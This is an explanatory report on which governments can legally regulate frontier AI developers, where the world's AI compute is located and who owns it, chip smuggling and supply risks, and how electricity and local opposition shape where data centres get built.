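# Where frontier AI developers, researchers and data centres are, and which governments can regulate them

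## How a government gets legal power over an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. Most of these few companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the others are Chinese. People in nearly every country use their products, so governments everywhere have reasons to want a say in how they are built. But most governments have none of the companies' head offices, computers or engineers on their territory. The law of jurisdiction governs whether a government can lawfully give orders to a company abroad, and what it can do if the company refuses. This law is much older than AI, and courts and diplomats worked out most of it in disputes over ships, cartels and pipeline equipment.

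### What a developer needs, and how fast each thing can move

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers design the training, and investors and customers pay for it.

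A developer may own little of the computing infrastructure it uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had also committed roughly $800 billion to compute, the computing power used to train and run models. At least $269 billion is owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). These three are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which own most AI data centres. They rent computing power to Anthropic and also resell its models.

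*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's concept of "interdependence sovereignty", meaning a government's ability to regulate the information, goods, people and capital that cross its borders. A frontier developer depends on all four, and they cross borders at very different speeds.

Model weights are the fastest part of an AI developer to move abroad. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A line carrying 100 gigabits a second can send it in about 80 seconds, and the fastest links between data centres can send it in about a second. Moving money takes perhaps a day. A researcher with the right to work in the new country can start there within weeks, though needing a visa may add months. Chips can be flown over in days, but they need a powered and cooled building, and the US government may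 require an export licence first. A data centre can't be moved, so the developer has to build or rent another one, and a new site with a large grid connection takes years. A developer that leaves a country also gives up its customers there.

A government gets more leverage over an AI developer from buildings and customers than from model weights. If it confiscates a copy of the weights, a developer with other copies loses nothing, though the government may gain a working model.

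ModelCo, a company invented for this example, is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco. It trains its models in Tennessee, rents servers in Norway, employs a British researcher in London and sells to customers in France. Much of this is ordinary. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office.

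### Making rules, judging cases, enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three parts: the authority to lay down legal norms (prescriptive), to decide competing claims (adjudicative) and to ensure compliance with the law (enforcement) (Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*). Ryngaert's *Jurisdiction* treats them as linked and even sequential, since a state that makes a rule presumably wants people to follow it. For ModelCo, the sequence might start with a French or EU rule on the safety of AI models, continue with a ruling that ModelCo broke it, and end with an official seizing money from the company's bank account.

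States face much tighter limits on enforcing their laws abroad than on making rules about foreign events or judging them. The leading case is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. Turkey had put a Frenchman on trial after a French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals. The Permanent Court of International Justice was evenly split, and its president cast the deciding vote to find nothing unlawful in the trial. The Court held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. Kamminga thinks the Court put the first point too generously, and that in practice a state needs a "sufficient connection" to a foreign event to make rules about it or judge it. On the second point, Kamminga finds no real dispute that enforcement on foreign soil without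 the host state's consent is "absolutely unlawful".

Governments can agree to help enforce each other's laws. EU countries enforce one another's civil judgments under a common regulation, and police forces often help each other informally. But a French inspector who wants to search ModelCo's site in Tennessee needs American permission, however strong the French case is.

### The grounds for making a rule

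The "sufficient connection" usually rests on one of a few grounds of jurisdiction.

Territory is the least contested basis for legal power over an AI developer. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, excerpted on the teaching site H2O, recognises a state's authority over "persons, property, and conduct within its territory". Norway can therefore regulate servers located there, and Britain can regulate work that a researcher does in London.

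A state can regulate its nationals abroad. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* covers the activities of a state's nationals "outside as well as within its territory", and Kamminga confirms that nationals include companies. The United States can therefore regulate what ModelCo does on its Norwegian servers. Britain could likewise make rules for a British citizen who has moved to San Francisco. The restatement also lets a state make rules against certain foreign conduct directed at its security, but Kamminga warns that the conditions for doing so are ill-defined.

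The effects principle lets a government regulate foreign conduct that has substantial consequences inside its country. American judges stated it in a 1945 case about an aluminium cartel, and the EU has since relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. If someone used ModelCo's model to attack French hospitals, France could claim legal power over ModelCo because of the damage, even if ModelCo had never sold anything in France. How large or direct the effect must be remains unsettled.

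Kamminga's list of principles does not include market access, which is perhaps better understood as a way for a government to use its power over its territory. A government sets conditions on what people may sell within its borders, and some of those conditions concern what the seller did elsewhere. The United States bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or injure more ocean mammals than American standards allow. It can apply this rule to fishing far away because the fish have to come through an American port. The EU's AI Act similarly sets conditions on models offered in Europe. The EU's own courts have sometimes limited the reach of its rules. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines to remove links outside the EU.

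These grounds overlap, so two governments can both have a lawful claim over the same act and make conflicting demands. Kamminga observes that states pick whichever ground suits their policy. In 1982 the United States forbade even non-American firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it set penalties for foreign firms that dealt in property confiscated by Cuba. Other governments protested and used blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with a foreign rule. A company subject to both laws cannot obey one without breaking the other. The United States eventually suspended enforcement.

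### Home, host and market countries

Governments can be sorted by which parts of an AI developer's business are within their borders. The home country is where the developer has its charter and headquarters, a host country is where a data centre is located, and a market country is where the developer offers its model. The United States is ModelCo's home country and also a host, because of a data centre in Tennessee. Norway is only a host. France is a market country, though the EU counts as one market and makes many of the rules. Britain is none of the three, and ModelCo's only connection to it is one employee.

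A host government's claim over a data centre is weaker if a foreign company runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by value. They count three governments that may claim authority over the same data centre (the host's, the operator's and the users'), but stress that a claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a related scheme from Hawkins and colleagues, which adds the chip supplier's nationality. If ModelCo's Norwegian landlord turns out to be an American cloud company with American chips, the US government has three ways to claim authority over the data centre near Oslo.

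### A lawful rule with nothing to seize

A government's law can apply to a foreign AI company without being successfully enforced. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. European privacy law, the GDPR, applies to foreign companies that process Europeans' data in certain ways, and regulators in several EU countries ruled that Clearview had broken it. By April 2025 they had fined the company about €100 million, and Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found that it had paid none of it.

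Clearview appeared to have no offices, assets or legal representative in the EU, and no treaty obliges American authorities to collect a European administrative fine. The Greek regulator sent its penalty notice through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which could not deliver it because nobody from the company came to receive it. Greek officials then admitted that they could not begin collecting the fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe, and one told Solomon that the regulator had never expected to be paid.

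Clearview also disputes the rule itself, maintaining that it has no customers or place of business in the EU and does nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. In Britain, the Court of Appeal heard a similar argument in October 2026, in a dispute over a £7.5 million fine. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) presented the hearing as a test of how far UK law extends to foreign firms. Clearview argues there that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). A win for the regulator would settle that the rule is lawful, but it would not bring any Clearview property into Britain.

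Regulators in this position look for people or companies they can reach. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who may one day travel to Austria, where the authorities could reach them. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) described the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have struggled. The European Commission has taken a similar approach with its ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It is asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps get to users through their platforms, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*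 (2026).

Collecting a fine can be slow even when the company is within a government's reach. Ireland's data regulator, which oversees several American technology companies with European bases in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains that a court must confirm each fine before it falls due. A court can end the delay in Ireland, but Greece has no procedure to wait for.

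### What each government could do to ModelCo

The table applies these ideas to ModelCo. It assumes that each government has passed suitable laws and obtains any warrant or judgment those laws require. Federal law and the US Constitution restrict what the three American states may do.

| Government | Connection | What it could order | What it could seize or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Home and host | Licences for exports of chips or models; an end to foreign access; records from ModelCo's servers anywhere | Accounts, machines and copies of the weights on US soil; executives, by arrest |
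| Delaware | Charter | Changes in how directors run the company, after a shareholder lawsuit | The charter; shares, for debts of their owners |
| California | Head office | Safety documents, incident reports, testimony from staff | Office equipment, files and local bank accounts |
| Tennessee | Training site | Compliance with building, pollution and tax rules | The building and the machines in it; operation without a permit |
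| Norway | Host of rented servers | Disconnection by the landlord; preservation of data | The servers and any weights stored on them |
| Britain | One researcher | Testimony; limits on the work done in London | The researcher's laptop and papers; the researcher, by arrest |
| France and the EU | Market | Safety duties, fines, withdrawal of the model | Money that French customers owe; sales through local resellers |

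Norway has less power over ModelCo than the table suggests. Its police can seize the servers, but ModelCo could delete the weights from them within minutes and keep using the copies in Tennessee. If ModelCo had encrypted the disks and kept the keys in San Francisco, the police could not read the copy they seized. Norway's leverage comes from depriving ModelCo of computing capacity, which matters a great deal if ModelCo has nowhere else to run its models that month, but very little otherwise.

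Britain can question a researcher in London and forbid certain work there, but the researcher can move to California within weeks. Britain could still apply its law to a British citizen in California, but it could arrest them only if they returned or the United States cooperated.

France has no ModelCo office to search. Unlike the Greek regulator facing Clearview, it does have customers who owe ModelCo money, and a court can order them to pay the state instead. France can also seek money from resellers. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported, in a wire item on Anthropic's IPO documents, that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States and about 47% of its sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. Those partners have European offices and bank accounts. The larger threat is to ModelCo's future sales, and that threat is stronger the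 more of its income ModelCo earns in Europe.

A developer's home country has much stronger powers, and the United States has used them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to all access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it would have to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), by Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discusses the "unprecedented"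 controls. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A similar order to ModelCo would cut off the researcher in London and the customers in France on the same day, and neither the British nor the French government could lawfully make ModelCo's American staff turn the model back on.

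## Where the computing power is

An AI chip can be located in one country while companies from other countries own and use it, as with the servers that ModelCo rents in Norway. A country's "share of AI compute" may therefore mean the chips inside its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use, and these amounts can be very different.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the positions in the AI supply chain held by each country's companies with those located in the country. Swiss companies held nine positions, but Switzerland hosted only one. Vietnamese companies held one, while Vietnam hosted four, including a stage of chip assembly and testing.

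### Counting chips of different kinds

Most of the figures on AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry. Because AI chips differ so much in power, the group converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines a chip's rating as the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two data centres with the same rating may do different amounts of useful work.

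Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. The world's stock had tripled within the year, so figures for each country's share can go out of date quickly.

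### Where the chips stand

The United States has 72% of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, and China has about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This October 2026 estimate relies on customs records, because a few factories in East Asia make nearly all advanced AI chips and most chips cross a border on the way to a data centre. Epoch AI combines those records with data on domestic production, so the Chinese figure includes chips made in China.

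Customs records list goods by type and price, so analysts have to work out the computing power inside. Someone may also ship a server on from its first destination without declaring it. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

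Epoch AI's older figures come from a list of clusters, groups of chips that work together as one machine. Researchers added up the performance of each country's known clusters, using sources such as company announcements and news reports. In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share of the total at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. The count leaves out any cluster that nobody has written about. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because there is so little public information about China's computing infrastructure.

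The list gives China the larger share even though it is known to undercount China. One likely reason is that it misses many American clusters too. Some of the difference may also be real, since American cloud companies bought heavily after May 2025 while Nvidia's official exports to China paused. But the two figures come from different methods, so they do not establish that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. Both methods give the United States nearly three-quarters.

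China also publishes an official total, which was 788 exaflops in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. At the H100's speed for the 16-bit arithmetic used in that figure, the total is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents.

All other countries together have about 18% of the world's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Most of Europe's share is in the Nordic countries. The Gulf states, Japan, India, Malaysia, Canada and others share the remaining 13% or so, and many countries have almost nothing. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers found AI chips in the large cloud companies' data centre regions in only 33 countries, and only 24 of those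 had chips suited to training models.

### Rankings that count unbuilt data centres

The Gulf plans to build much more computing capacity than it has now. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has announced three sites totalling 3.5 gigawatts. For comparison, Europe 2031 put the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026) still considered the region well placed after the war with Iran began. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction.

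Some rankings count such plans as working data centres. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the Texas company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the Emirates with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. China comes seventh, with 400,000. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the result under the headline *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

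These totals cannot describe 2025, because the Emirates' figure alone is larger than all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of that year. TRG took its data from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes planned sites, labelled as planned. One entry is the second phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, with about 20 million H100-equivalents, a number marked as a very rough estimate. China ranks low in lists like this because its plans are rarely public. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters for that reason.

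### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Epoch AI starts with chipmakers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. It runs simulations to see how much the uncertain numbers could change the result. The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sellers usually book a sale when they hand over the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, so a chip can count as owned months before anyone switches it on. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and Epoch AI doesn't try to determine who holds legal title.

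The 71% leaves out several large American owners. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, owned most of the at least 600,000 H100-equivalents that xAI used at the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world total. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, probably owned more. Including these two, American companies own more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

Governments outside the United States have tried to build national computing capacity, and Nvidia calls the purchases they support "sovereign AI". These made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of the projects. Some of those companies may be foreign. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 56% by value of the foreign projects with a reported AI use, a larger share than in their sample as a whole. They stopped collecting data in 2024 and could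 not identify an operator for 36% of the total value, so the true American share may be higher. How much legal power this gives the US government over a data centre abroad is a separate question.

### Who uses them

In the ownership figures, the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent belongs to their landlords.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

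| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under 2 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI itself, now part of SpaceX |

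The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's equipment. By this estimate, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The five developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest went to other AI companies and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

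A developer's total depends on whether it includes the chips that cloud companies use to run the developer's models. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI does not control those chips and may be unable to switch them to research. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Anthropic pays for the compute when its models run on another company's cloud service, so Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that treating the two cases differently may shift the developers' figures by 10% to 25%.

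The company using a data centre's chips can change without the chips moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from its competitor xAI. The deal did not change Tennessee's authority over the building, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also covers part of the newer Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year.

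Companies can also rent computing power in other countries. For example, a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia through a cloud service, which US export rules generally allowed in April 2026, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. The chips would count as Malaysian by location and perhaps American by ownership, although a Chinese company was using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that its national totals may not show who uses the computing power, since many of the systems it lists are open to remote users.

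OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in a year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Such growth would need enormous spending, but if anything like it happened, two companies based in San Francisco would be using most of the world's AI compute.

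### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers themselves) in September 2026, more than the city of San Diego's average demand of about 800 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it by November with 1,037 megawatts, though Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity.

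Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the data centre has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, and that it cost $6.4 billion. Its computing capacity is about 7% of Colossus 2's.

Huawei doesn't publish these numbers. Analysts at Epoch AI study satellite photographs for signs that a building is working, such as spinning cooling fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They estimate the building's power from its cooling equipment, then estimate the number of chips from that power, company statements and what is known about the supply of Huawei's chips. They revise these estimates as evidence comes in, and on 6 November 2026 they lowered the Horinger figure from 89,000 to 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. They expect it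 to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, for the same reason. Gigawatts are useful for planning a power grid, but they overstate China's computing capacity relative to that of the United States.

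### Chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. Indictments and news investigations describe chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them. All the known allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have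 not tested most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may have gone elsewhere.

To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess the share of smuggling that investigators detect. It chose 25% as its central value, with a wide margin, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess is the weakest part of the calculation. After also allowing for false or exaggerated reports, Epoch AI arrived at a median estimate of about 530,000.

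The other evidence comes from inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an estimate for buyers who import directly, for a total of about 700,000. The similarity of the two totals is reassuring, but both estimates rely on the same small body of journalism and share some cases.

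A newer estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If these chips provided as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's equipment did in 2025, they would amount to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch AI's range. The article is from December 2026, so its figure may include almost another year of smuggling.

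Smuggling on this scale raises China's share substantially but barely reduces the American lead. By the end of 2025, China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, about 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises its share to about 9%, with a range of 7% to 14%. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Adding these chips to the 10% in the customs-based estimate could count some of them twice, because the records of Chinese imports may already include them.

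### The factories in Taiwan

American companies design most AI chips but manufacture hardly any of them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei supply the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. The four American companies depend on TSMC to make their chips, and TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan.

An AI chip has three main inputs, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks separately. TSMC makes the logic chip, the part that calculates, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Stacks of very fast memory come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging, most of which TSMC also does, joins the logic and memory closely enough to exchange data at high speed. A shortage of any of the three limits how many chips can be finished.

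Manufacturers can't replace this capacity quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production has become the main limit on how fast AI compute can grow, and that new factories take years to build. TSMC has a growing plant in Arizona, but it started making its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and aims to make them in Arizona by 2028, according to *Geopolitics*, an online guide to the chip industry.

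A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most new supply of chips, but those already in data centres would still work. The United States would keep its large stock, though every country would have trouble adding to its own. China would also be affected, despite having its own chip industry. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China's is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one.

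Huawei is China's main alternative to foreign chips, and by early 2026 it had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of new AI compute, partly because Nvidia's official sales had paused. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached about the same figure, even with generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced equipment because of American and allied export controls, and fast memory is scarce. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

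### How much compute US law touches

The United States can claim authority over computing power based on where it is located, who operates it or who supplies the chips, and each basis covers a different amount of the world's compute. The 72% by location and the 71% by ownership are close only by coincidence, since American cloud companies have many chips abroad and other companies own some of the chips in the United States.

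The United States hosts 72% of AI compute, and about 18% is outside both the United States and China. American companies operate roughly half of foreign data centres by value, so the compute on American soil and the compute they operate abroad would together make up about 81% of the total. This estimate is rough because the foreign sample includes planned sites and ordinary data centres.

Regulation of chip designers reaches the most computing power, since even the chips smuggled into China are American designs. American export law can still apply to a chip once it is abroad, but US officials have far more power over a chip that Nvidia has not yet shipped than over one already running in Inner Mongolia.

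| Basis of the US claim | Share of AI compute | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Location: chips in the United States | About 72% of compute acquired since 2022 | Misses chips that travelled on without a customs record |
| Ownership: the five American hyperscalers | 71% at the end of 2025 | Leaves out SpaceX, CoreWeave and others; with them, over 75% |
| Location or operation: chips in the United States, or abroad with an American operator | Roughly 80% | Relies on data about foreign operators from 2024 |
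| Chip supply: chips that American companies designed | Over 96% of the 2026 output of the five main designers | Leaves out smaller designers |

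## How electricity and local opposition decide where data centres go next

The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute today, but companies still have to find sites for the chips they will buy over the next five years. The largest data centres need so much electricity that grid companies, equipment makers and county councils can decide where they go.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, tracks data centre construction by satellite. The capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026.

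### The load of a gigawatt campus

Suppose that ModelCo, the invented developer, plans a campus with 1,000 megawatts of power for its computers, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in September 2026. Cooling and losses in the electrical equipment add to the load. Power usage effectiveness is the power the whole site draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. If it is 1.2, the site needs 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 megawatts.

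The campus would use 10.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at full load, or 8.4 TWh at an average load of 80%. The lower figure is 1.7% of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand. Enlit, an energy industry publication, gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres as 465 TWh, enough for about 55 campuses like ModelCo's at 80% load.

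Developers care most about "time to power", the wait before a site has electricity. The price of electricity matters less. If ModelCo paid $50 more per megawatt-hour in one country than in another, its annual bill would be $420 million higher, whereas Anthropic's Colossus lease can cost $15 billion a year. When computing power is worth that much, a year's delay costs far more than expensive electricity does.

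### Grid queues, gas turbines and permits

Before connecting a data centre, a grid operator has to check that its lines and power stations can carry the load, and it may have to build more. Over 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and large consumers, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. A 2025 IEA analysis estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

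Many of the projects in the queues are speculative. The energy research firm BloombergNEF reports in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) that when Ohio Power began requiring large customers to commit money, its pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. The firm found better evidence for requiring financial commitments than for requiring only that a project be well advanced. Most of the policies it reviewed are too new to judge.

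A developer may be able to connect sooner by agreeing to use less electricity when supply is short. The IEA estimates that more flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of queued projects. AI data centres need large batteries anyway, because their load can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. These batteries could also help a site get through a brief cut in supply.

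Some American developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by burning gas on site. An on-site plant needs more capacity than the data centre uses, because it must keep supplying power when a turbine fails and follow sudden swings in demand. The IEA puts the extra capacity at 30% to 70%, so ModelCo's 1,200-megawatt campus would need a gas plant of roughly 1,560 to 2,040 megawatts.

Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the wait for one is about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings. Transformers take two to three years. On-site gas therefore mainly helps developers who ordered early or can buy someone else's place in the queue. The newsletter reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, nearly all in the United States, but are building only 5.6. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts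 of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030.

ModelCo would also need permits for its building, and perhaps for its gas plant's emissions and any wetlands it fills. Federal requirements have loosened. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that a court ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act has let dozens of data centres skip a slow federal permit. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency also exempted gas plants with no grid connection from some acid rain rules.

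### Getting power in other countries

Developers face long waits for grid connections in the United States and much of Europe, and BloombergNEF says grid constraints are delaying projects in both. Several European countries now choose which data centres to connect first. Spain ranks applicants by sustainability, and German grid operators favour projects that are technically ready. In France, the state-owned power company EDF offers sites by tender and takes price into account. Ireland requires developers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. A government that rations connections can set conditions before a data centre is built, when the developer has most reason to accept them.

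Britain's 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of them will probably never be built.

China's main constraint is the supply of advanced chips, but the chips it has use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2. At that ratio, a Chinese operator would need electricity at about 40% of the American price to have the same power bill for the same computing.

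The war with Iran has made the Gulf's planned campuses riskier to build. The IEA notes that data centres have been targets in conflict zones, and that the energy crisis could affect where companies build new ones. Disruption to gas supplies has also raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

Data centres can connect to the grid relatively quickly in some emerging markets, but BloombergNEF warns that they may run largely on coal there. Its report covers Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia.

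### New York's pause and the November elections

In the United States, local opposition has become as serious an obstacle as the grid. In a poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). A Pew survey in September found that about three in five would not want one in their community. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution.

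Opponents blocked or delayed at least 106 data centres, with about $198 billion of planned investment, in the first half of 2026. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites this count from the monitoring group Data Center Watch. Both figures include projects that may open only a few months late, so the amount of construction lost is smaller than these totals.

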